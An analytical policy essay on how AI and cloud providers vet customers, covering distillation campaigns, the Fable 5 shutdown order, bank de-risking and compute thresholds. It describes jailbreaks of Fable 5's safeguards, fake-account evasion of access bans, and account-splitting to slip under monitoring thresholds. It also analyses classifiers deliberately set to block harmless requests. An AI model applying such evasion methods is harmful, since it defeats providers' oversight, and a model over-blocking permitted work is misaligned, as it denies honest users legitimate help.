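People who use these intermediaries are often harmed. Some resellers save their users' conversations without permission and sell them. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users in requests that it traced to Xiaomi, which was replaying its own customers' conversations through Claude. Many of those conversations had come through services that let developers switch between models, which developers in the United States and Europe commonly use for ordinary reasons. Banning every intermediary would shut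 out those developers too.

Whether a customer counts as an evader can also depend on the provider. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The sales were legal, but Anthropic bars such subsidiaries, so an Alibaba engineer in Singapore could be a customer of one American company and banned by another.

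### Later disclosures

OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google said it had stopped attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning abilities with more than 100,000 prompts, The Hacker News reports. Google added that such attacks mainly threaten the companies that develop models and don't usually put ordinary users at risk.

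In its September report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
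| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The Alibaba total is more than nine times the combined total of the three February campaigns, even though Anthropic had announced better detection in between. Anthropic may have become better at finding such campaigns, or the campaigns may have grown, and its figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures also don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on the practice.

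#### What the accused say

The accused companies have said little in public. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that, after the American agencies' advisory in September, no company was known to have rebutted the allegations point by point.

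In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, in Chinese).

The joke is partly fair, but Xia left out that Fable was also available for a few days from 9 June, before the government's order forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Moonshot could also have trained a nearly finished model on Fable's answers. Outside researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation. The agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data.

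The Chinese government has replied more fully. In July its commerce ministry denied that the country's success depended on distillation and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

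That is a fair point about distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts. Using them would break Anthropic's terms whatever the customer did with the answers. Still, Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust a company with a commercial interest in the matter. The government advisory makes the accusations more likely to be broadly right, though the agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

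### How many flags are right

Someone must decide what to do about the accounts that monitoring flags. As a made-up example, suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 0.1% are abusive. A good detector might catch 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones.

It flags 900 of the 1,000 abusive accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 flags, only about 8% are right. In general, if b is the share of accounts that are abusive, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then

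**share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)**

| Abusive accounts | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

If 1% of accounts are abusive, about half of the accounts the same detector flags are abusive. A provider can't choose how common abuse is, but it can try to reduce false alarms. When 0.1% of accounts are abusive, a tenfold reduction in false alarms also brings the abusive share of flagged accounts to about half. Catching more of the abusive accounts helps very little. Even if the detector caught all of them, with the same 1% false alarm rate, only about 9% of the accounts it flagged would be abusive.

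A provider that banned every flagged account would mostly ban honest customers. Links between accounts help tell resellers from honest customers, because false alarms usually fall on unrelated people, while the accounts in a reseller's network have things in common. A flagged account that shares a payment card with 40 other flagged accounts deserves much more suspicion than one on its own.

The provider can also ask flagged users to verify their identity. Anthropic can require this when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In the example, suppose that 5% of honest users fail or give up when asked for ID. About 500 honest users would lose access if the provider asked only flagged accounts, compared with about 50,000 if it asked everybody. An organised evader with good documents would still get through, but would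 need documents for each flagged account.

#### When the customer doesn't know

Some responses to a flag are harder for an honest customer to notice. The American agencies advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that models trained on those answers turn out worse. An evader who doesn't notice may keep collecting bad data, whereas a ban would prompt them to open another account.

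But if only 8% of flags were right, most of the people receiving these altered answers would be honest. Someone whose account is closed knows there is something to appeal, but a scientist who gets slightly worse answers may blame the model, or may use them without noticing. A provider should be much surer of a flag before altering answers than before asking for a passport.

The agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows. A legitimate developer with a new subscription and a close deadline might well do the same.

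### Harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks

Providers also monitor individual requests, and Anthropic has been unusually open about its false alarms. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful cybersecurity requests and block the model from answering them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that honest users would find this frustrating.

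Besides catching ambiguous requests, the margin reduces the harm from wordings that get past a model's safeguards. People constantly look for such wordings, and most of the successful ones work only for a narrow task. If the margin is wide, that task is likely to be harmless.

According to Anthropic's account of the June incident, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. The government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

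On these facts, the block burdens honest programmers to withhold something that an attacker could get from an older model. It may still be worthwhile if it also stops related requests that only Fable 5 could answer well, but Anthropic did not show that it does. Anthropic also published no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't estimate the burden.

Even a low rate of wrongful blocks would often disrupt programmers, because they send many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, someone who sent 200 a day would have two blocked per day on average, and about an 87% chance of at least one on any given day. Misuse is probably also much rarer among requests than among accounts. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of blocked requests would be malicious, even if the classifier caught 90% of the malicious ones.

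Anthropic reduces the harm from mistaken blocks by telling Fable 5 users when the classifier has blocked their request and having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it instead. That may be good enough for most debugging, but it is less helpful to someone defending a hospital's network who chose Fable 5 because older models had missed something.

The safeguards seem to discourage some organised evaders. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

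## When providers refuse whole groups

A provider that finds it too expensive or too risky to check and monitor customers can refuse a whole group of them instead. Banks have done this to charities and to firms that send money abroad. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models, because the US government had barred foreigners from using them and the company couldn't tell quickly enough who was foreign.

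### The provider's calculation

A provider that cares about its profit accepts a customer only if

**P ≥ k + q·L**

P is the profit the provider expects from the customer before these costs, k is the cost of checking them, q is the chance that they cause a violation, and L is what a violation would cost the provider in penalties and other losses. In the invented examples below, L is $5 million.

| Customer | P | k | q | q·L | What is left |
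|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at home | $100 | $5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | $90 |
| Student in a country thought risky | $100 | $60 | 1 in 100,000 | $50 | −$10 |
| Company in the same country | $5,000 | $500 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $4,000 |

The provider refuses the student abroad to avoid losing $10. If it accepted 10,000 such students, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them caused a violation. It accepts the company, which is ten times as likely to cause one, because the company brings in fifty times the profit. So the calculation can favour large customers, including organised evaders who want thousands of chips, over safe ones.

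The calculation also leaves out what customers lose. If access is worth $50 to each student beyond what they pay, refusing all 10,000 costs them $500,000 and saves the provider $100,000.

Providers rarely know q, so they have to guess it, often for a whole country. One well-publicised case can raise the guess for everyone there. If every provider then refuses customers from that country, nobody collects the records that might show the guess was too high.

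### Charities and money-transfer firms

De-risking is when a provider refuses a whole class of customers to avoid the cost or liability of checking each one. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021) looked at two classes of bank customers that complain of de-risking: charities working in countries with a high risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, and money transmitters, which send people's money abroad, often to relatives. Both reported closed accounts and delayed or refused transfers.

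Bank representatives told GAO that they limited these customers largely because of the anti-money-laundering rules. Many such countries lack transparent financial systems, so tracing where funds end up is expensive (a high k). Banks also expected closer scrutiny from regulators if they took these customers, and weren't sure what the regulators wanted (a high q·L). P is often low as well. Money transmitters have relatively low margins and may not be profitable customers for a bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *De-Banking/De-Risking*.

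The US Treasury's first strategy on de-risking, published in April 2023, added a third group, foreign banks that send only a small volume of payments through American banks. A small country's banks may need this service, called correspondent banking, to make payments in dollars. The U.S. Treasury Department (2023) warned that de-risking blocks humanitarian aid and disaster relief, and can harm the economies of strategically important regions by holding up remittances.

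The official reviews contain much less information about how many customers banks have dropped. GAO's 2021 review relied partly on five discussion groups, each with two to five organisations that GAO had not chosen at random. The discussions are good evidence of the banks' reasons but can't provide a refusal rate. GAO had earlier surveyed more than 400 banks and studied remittances to four countries. It then recommended that the Treasury assess to what extent remittances were moving from banks to other channels, which suggests the government didn't know.

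Banks also often avoid American cannabis businesses, which many states allow although federal law has long forbidden the trade. The number of banks and credit unions filing suspicious-activity reports specific to cannabis rose from 447 in fiscal year 2015 to 1,134 in 2019, then fell to 1,029 in 2024, according to GAO. The filings are only a rough sign of how many banks serve the industry. Owners still report closed accounts, high fees and expensive loans.

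Instead of refusing a risky customer, a bank can charge them more until P covers the other costs. A surcharge of $10 would have been enough for the student in the example. Surcharges would be awkward for an AI company that sells subscriptions at one published price, particularly if they depended on the customer's country.

#### How much of this do the rules cause?

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2023) names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions to refuse whole groups of customers. Lawyers who advise banks objected. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argues that the Treasury played down soaring compliance costs and the risk of enforcement, which make many of these customers' accounts unprofitable. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticizes the Treasury's explanation of the causes.

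Part of this dispute is about definitions. The Treasury counts compliance costs among the things that determine profitability, so it can class dropping a customer because k is too high as a business decision. A better test is whether the bank would keep the same customer if checking them cost no more than checking anybody else. In the invented table, the two students bring in the same profit before checks and expected penalties, so those costs explain the whole difference between them. But if customers in some places are more likely to launder money, a rule that makes banks take that into account is working as intended, and the only fault is any reaction beyond what the extra risk justifies.

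Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* points out that the Treasury defines de-risking more narrowly than Congress did in 2020. The law covers restrictions on a single customer and lists profitability among the motives. The Treasury is mainly concerned with "wholesale, indiscriminate" decisions about broad categories of customers, and leaves out considered decisions about a customer's risk. A bank that assessed each of its money transmitters separately and then dropped them all might therefore not be de-risking under the Treasury's definition.

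Later reviews found another motive. In late 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, released preliminary findings that major banks had policies with reputational or values-based criteria, according to *US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking*. Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, planned to stop its examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. That would remove one source of pressure, but it would not reduce the cost of checking a charity in a war zone.

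GAO also asked whether a US agency could carry funds into the riskiest countries itself. Treasury staff worried that this would give those countries less reason to reform. The exclusion therefore puts pressure on a government, but it also hurts the people waiting for the money.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

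On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that the government called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. The order came early that evening, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

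In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreigners either model without a licence, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

In the inequality, q is usually small. Here it was practically 1, because Anthropic had foreign users it couldn't identify and would have broken the order at once by leaving the models on. No profit would have justified that. Switching off accounts with foreign addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that a cloud service knows its users only by an email address, an IP address and a registration form that doesn't include nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software.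 The order also didn't stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

#### What each side said

According to David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, a trusted partner found the jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei could be reached. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat.

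Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

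In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic's position on this jailbreak, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

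Anthropic's critics had a fair point about its marketing. The company had described its first Mythos model as too dangerous for wide release, and a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

#### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular transaction by writing privately to the company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to stop deals with specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

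The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited number of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted people of every foreign nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, and notes that the letter didn't identify the intelligence uses that the models made possible.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, a "deemed export". An employee who works directly with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, probably receives the technology. An ordinary user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing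 as a service outside its rules.

The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can extract its abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

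The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis, that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter restricted whole models and named no such items. The essay concludes that the legal backing is "novel and uncertain", which seems right, especially for foreigners already in the United States. When BIS restricted remote access to chips in November, it avoided a similar difficulty by requiring the licence for the chips.

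Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the law sets for controlling emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

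Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). EFF, a digital-rights group, objects on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that code is speech.

#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Anthropic no longer had to work out which of an approved customer's engineers were American, but the change didn't help people whose employers weren't on the list.

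The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Some reports in June falsely said that the models had already come back with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) withdrew its own story that Anthropic had restored Fable around 18 June with compulsory identity checks and blocks by nationality. Both models were still off on 22 June, when it published the correction. The corrected page still wrongly lists green-card holders among the people barred.

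A related rumour linked the order to Anthropic's ordinary identity checks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explains that the company had updated its privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and had begun work on the checks months earlier. An Anthropic engineer said the checks were unrelated to the order. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced it for users "globally" and mentioned no nationality checks.

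### Countries and owners that companies exclude

AI companies also exclude groups when no government has ordered them to. Anthropic, for example, extended its ban on unsupported regions such as China to companies mostly owned by people or firms there. It said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, that their products might end up serving the military, and that they might use Claude to train competing models.

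The last reason has the most public evidence, from the copying campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026. The largest of those campaigns used fraudulent accounts to get around the ban after it took effect, while the ban still blocks subsidiaries that give their real names.

US law doesn't seem to require such a broad ban, since OpenAI and Google have lawfully sold to subsidiaries that Anthropic refuses. The calculation may come out differently for Anthropic. If it thinks a customer might copy its best model, L includes the business it would lose to the copy, so even a large, profitable account may not be worth having.

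Bans based on location, nationality or ownership each exclude different honest people, and none depends on what the customer wants to do. A ban by location refuses a French engineer who moves to Shanghai and accepts a Chinese engineer who moves to Paris, while a ban by nationality does the reverse. Under a majority-ownership rule, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority shareholder loses access for all its staff, including Swedes, while a rival with a 49% Chinese shareholder keeps it.

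Excluded customers may also go elsewhere, a drawback that individual providers don't take into account. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June shutdown showed allied countries they could lose a frontier model overnight, which strengthens the case for building their own. It also predicts that some developing countries will turn to models they can download and run themselves, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

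## Deciding whom to check, and how strictly

A provider that doesn't want to refuse whole groups of customers or ask everyone for a passport has to decide whom to check. Banks face the same decision and check riskier customers more strictly. Doing the same could spare most cloud customers and AI users a strict check, but an evader who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

### Lighter checks where the risk is low

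Under the risk-based approach, banks spend most of their effort on the customers most likely to launder money. A nervous bank can still check everyone strictly. The Financial Action Task Force revised its standard in February 2025 to discourage this, citing the roughly 1.4 billion people who have no bank account (FATF 2025).

Besides making countries encourage simpler checks, FATF told banks to consider varying their checks with the risk. It told supervisors to look at what a bank already does to reduce risk, so that banks don't overcomply. It also stopped treating customers whom a bank never meets in person as an example of higher risk, provided the bank has suitable safeguards. AI companies meet almost none of their users in person, so if they had copied the old wording, nearly all users would have counted as higher risk.

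Even a high-risk customer can have a basic account. According to FATF, banks in Singapore offer limited-purpose accounts to people with convictions for serious financial crimes, among others. The accounts cover basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely. The banks must also document their risk assessments and give people a clear way to challenge a refusal or closure. An AI company could similarly offer a restricted account to someone who fails an identity check.

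### Small accounts in India and Mexico

India has allowed "small accounts" since December 2010 for people who can't yet show an official identity document. The RBI, India's central bank, caps deposits at 100,000 rupees a year, withdrawals and transfers at 10,000 a month, and the balance at 50,000. According to RGB's *Basic Saving Bank Deposit Account*, a page for one bank's customers, an account lasts 12 months, or 24 if the holder proves they have applied for a document. The account cannot receive money from abroad until the holder completes the normal checks.

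These caps partly make up for the missing document. Passing 10 million stolen rupees through small accounts in a year would require at least 100 of them. Indian Overseas Bank's *SB Small*, a page last updated in June 2025, lists the same caps, so inflation has been reducing their real value for more than fourteen years.

The Indian government's Jan Dhan programme, which aims to give every family a basic bank account, had 587 million accounts in July 2026, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The magazine also reports that the share of adults with a bank account rose from 35% in 2011 to more than 89% in the World Bank's 2025 figures. But many Jan Dhan customers had ordinary identity documents, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from light identification. About 26% of Jan Dhan accounts were inoperative in December 2025, according to Rediff's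 *15 Cr Jan Dhan Accounts Inoperative* (2025).

Criminals can use dormant accounts as mule accounts, which pass on money that doesn't belong to the account holder. Bankers told Kayastha and Ghosh (*Mule accounts disrupt banks' deposit chase*, 2025) that this misuse was rising. By March 2026 India's government had shared details of more than 2.7 million mule accounts with banks and other firms (News On AIR, *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases*, 2026).

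That count covers every kind of bank account. Even if all 2.7 million were Jan Dhan accounts, they would make up less than 0.5% of the programme's accounts, though nobody knows how many mule accounts the banks have missed. Some of the abuse had little to do with light identification checks. TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026) reproduces a government answer to parliament about a case in which police arrested eight bank employees for allegedly sourcing mule accounts.

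Mexico created four levels of bank account in August 2011, with more paperwork and fewer restrictions at each higher level. According to the resolution in the official gazette (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2011), letting people open accounts remotely would considerably cut banks' costs. CGAP, a research partnership that works on financial services for the poor, reports in *Mexico's Tiered KYC* that customers opened 9.1 million accounts in the next two years, half of them at the lowest level.

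Most of the lowest-level accounts carried government payments that people had previously received on prepaid cards, so many of those customers were not new to the system. The second level, with 23% of the new accounts, looks more like genuine expansion. It included a product customers could open by phone and another they could get at convenience stores. CGAP had no figures on abuse but hoped later data would show that banks had the risks under control.

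Light rules also don't guarantee that a bank will want a customer. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that even with the tiers in place, the richest fifth of Mexicans was the only income group in which most adults had an account. In the earlier inequality, the tiers lower k, the cost of checking a customer, but P, the profit from a poor customer, may still be too small.

In June 2026 Mexico's central bank added an account level for small shops. According to the Mexican Bankers Association, ABM (2026), a shopkeeper can open this account online with an official ID and proof of address, and doesn't need a tax number. The account can receive up to 15,000 UDIs a month. The UDI is linked to inflation, so inflation won't erode the cap as it has India's. At most a fifth of the total can be cash, which is the hardest kind of payment to trace.

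### A threshold for rented compute

Cloud providers can decide whom to check by how much compute a customer rents. Egan and Heim suggested starting checks at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected only a handful of models to reach that level. They argued partly on grounds of fairness, since a company that can spend $50 million on one model can also afford the paperwork.

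In December 2023, Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was above every existing model but within reach of the next generation. Reaching it takes about 28 million H100-hours at full speed, or $56 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A university group with eight H100s would need about 400 years to reach it.

#### Why a fixed threshold ages

Suppose better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. A model that took 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers are using more compute. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months, and at that rate a developer now at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in 20 to 40 months.

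A threshold that nobody revises therefore covers more customers each year while missing more of the models that first caused concern. Lowering it would cover those models again but would mean checking many more ordinary companies. Egan and Heim also allow for raising it if society gets better at coping with what the models can do.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same weakness, although it is based on capacity rather than total operations. A customer with 700 H100s, under the rule's limit of roughly 760, could perform 10^25 operations in about five and a half months at full speed. After two years of the progress assumed above, that run would be equivalent to nearly 10^26 operations at today's efficiency.

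#### Adding accounts together

A developer could also rent computing power through ten companies that each stay under the threshold. Providers could counter this by adding together the usage of all accounts under common control, as banks add up one customer's cash deposits. But they would then have to know who controls their small customers, whom the threshold was supposed to exempt from checks.

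A scheme that checks only large customers still needs a little information from everybody. A company registration number, the name of any parent company and the payment details might be enough to link the accounts of careless evaders. They would not link ten shell companies with separate bank accounts and ten hired directors. To detect those, the provider would have to rely on patterns in how the chips are used, such as heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers.

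Egan and Heim also propose that providers track how much compute each customer has bought in total, because some customers buy more as they go. A provider would start the check as the customer approached the threshold, which would also give an honest developer time to find the documents before a training run had to stop.

Heim and Egan suggest using private set intersection, a cryptographic method, to catch customers who split their work between two providers. The providers could discover that they share a near-threshold customer without showing each other the rest of their lists. This works only if the customer uses the same identity at both.

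They also want the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on the total compute rented to each region. A surge of rentals just below the threshold could be a sign of splitting, but it could also come from many new start-ups.

Some of the largest developers don't rent computing power. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company with its own data centres shouldn't escape the rules by classing its use as internal. Otherwise, a threshold would cover a company that rents 20,000 chips but exempt a richer one that owns as many.

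### Stricter checks for particular abilities

For finished models, the amount of use is a good guide to some dangers but not to others. Someone who copies a model or resells access needs many answers, but someone who wants help with a dangerous pathogen may need only a few dozen and would never appear among the heaviest users.

A provider can deal with this by leaving ordinary use open, blocking the riskiest cyber and biology requests by default, and lifting the block for people with a legitimate need who pass an extra check. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already works roughly this way. A student who wants help with an essay isn't asked for identification, and a security tester who is asked for a passport at least knows why.

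Checking users only for specific abilities also does less harm to legitimate users who fail the check. If 10,000 of them need a blocked ability and 5% fail or give up, 500 people lose only that ability, whereas a check on whole accounts would deny them the model entirely.

This design works only if the blocks are hard to get around. Otherwise, evaders have no reason to apply for the stricter check, and only honest people will take it. The stricter check also has to require evidence of purpose, such as a security tester's contract or a biologist's laboratory safety approval.

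Independent researchers often have neither. An intermediate tier with narrower permissions and lighter paperwork, modeled on Mexico's new level for small shops, could include them. For example, an AI company could let an unaffiliated tester use the stronger tools only on servers that the tester proves they control by placing a code from the company on each one. Nothing comparable exists for biology, where the company can't see what happens in the lab.

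### The example again, checking only heavy users

In the earlier invented example, a provider checked a million legitimate users and 1,000 evaders, 200 of whom were organised. It lost 2,500 legitimate users for each organised evader it stopped.

Suppose the provider now checks only the 1% of accounts with the heaviest use. Organised evaders tend to be heavy users, so assume this group includes 180 of them, along with 10,000 legitimate users and no casual evaders. The failure rates stay at 5% for legitimate users and 10% for organised evaders.

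| | Check everyone | Check the top 1% | Check the top 1% after evaders split their accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users lost | 50,000 | 500 | 509 |
| Organised evaders stopped | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Legitimate users lost per organised evader stopped | 2,500 | 28 | No evader stopped |
| Casual evaders stopped | 720 | 0 | 0 |

The check itself is no better at telling people apart. If H is the number of legitimate users checked and E the number of organised evaders checked, then

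**legitimate users lost per organised evader stopped = (5% × H) / (10% × E)**

Checking only heavy users reduces H a hundredfold but E by a tenth, so the ratio of H to E falls by a factor of 90. This gain depends entirely on the assumption that organised evaders are heavy users.

#### How splitting undoes the gain

Organised evaders can make that assumption false by splitting their requests across accounts. Suppose the top 1% begins at 1,000 requests a day and an evader sends 20,000. If the evader spreads them evenly over 21 accounts, each account stays under the threshold. At $5 per extra account, avoiding the check costs $100.

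If all 180 evaders split their usage this way, the provider checks only honest people. A rule that checks a fixed share of users, such as "the top 1%", always selects somebody, so legitimate users fill the places the evaders have left. A 5% rule would still check 509 of the 10,180 users. This kind of splitting does happen: the accounts in the 2026 distillation campaign that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day.

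Linking accounts recovers part of the gain. If the provider can link half of the evaders' groups of accounts and count each group as one customer, 90 evaders return to the top 1% and the check stops 9 of them. The check then loses about 56 legitimate users for each evader it stops, twice as many as before the splitting but still far fewer than 2,500. Linking can also mistakenly group separate users together, such as the university class whose department pays for every account.

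Random checks would also make splitting riskier. If the provider checked 1% of all accounts each month, someone with one account would have a 1% chance of being asked for ID, while an evader with 21 accounts would have a 19% chance of being asked at least once. But at the same 5% rate, the provider would lose another 500 legitimate users a month.

### The case for checking everyone

An advantage of universal checks is that an evader can't avoid them by opening more accounts. Each new account needs its own document and face, so the check raises m, the cost of each additional account. In the earlier example, a universal check that raised m from $5 to $45 would raise the evader's break-even point from 200 accounts to 1,800.

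Checking everyone also reaches the dangerous person who makes few requests, and the casual evaders whom the other design ignores. It is simpler to explain, since nobody has to wonder why the company picked them. It also spares the company from ranking its customers by usage.

In the example, the universal check loses 49,500 more legitimate users and stops 2 more organised evaders and 720 more casual ones. If losing access costs each legitimate user $100, as assumed before, the check is worth it only if those 722 evaders would have done more than about $6,900 of harm each on average. That seems too high for people sharing a cheap login, but plausible if even a few of them were planning serious attacks.

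If only 0.1% of legitimate users gave up, the universal check would lose 990 more of them than the targeted one, and the harm needed to justify it would fall to about $140 per evader. A company with a very easy check could reasonably require it of everyone, but one that loses one user in twenty should first be sure it has a problem that blocks and account-linking can't handle.

### Models anyone can download

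No check applies to a model that people can run without an account. Anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model, remove its refusals with some further training, and run it on their own or rented machines. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones.

A free model that can do much of the same work reduces what an evader gains by getting past a check on a closed one. If an account with the closed model is worth $50 to an evader and the free model would provide $35 of that value, getting past the check gains the evader only $15. At the earlier example's costs, without a universal check, the evader now needs 900 accounts to break even, up from 200. Legitimate users who fail the check can also use the free model, so they lose less too. As the gap between the two models narrows, the check prevents less harm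 and does less damage to these users, though everyone who passes it still spends the same time.

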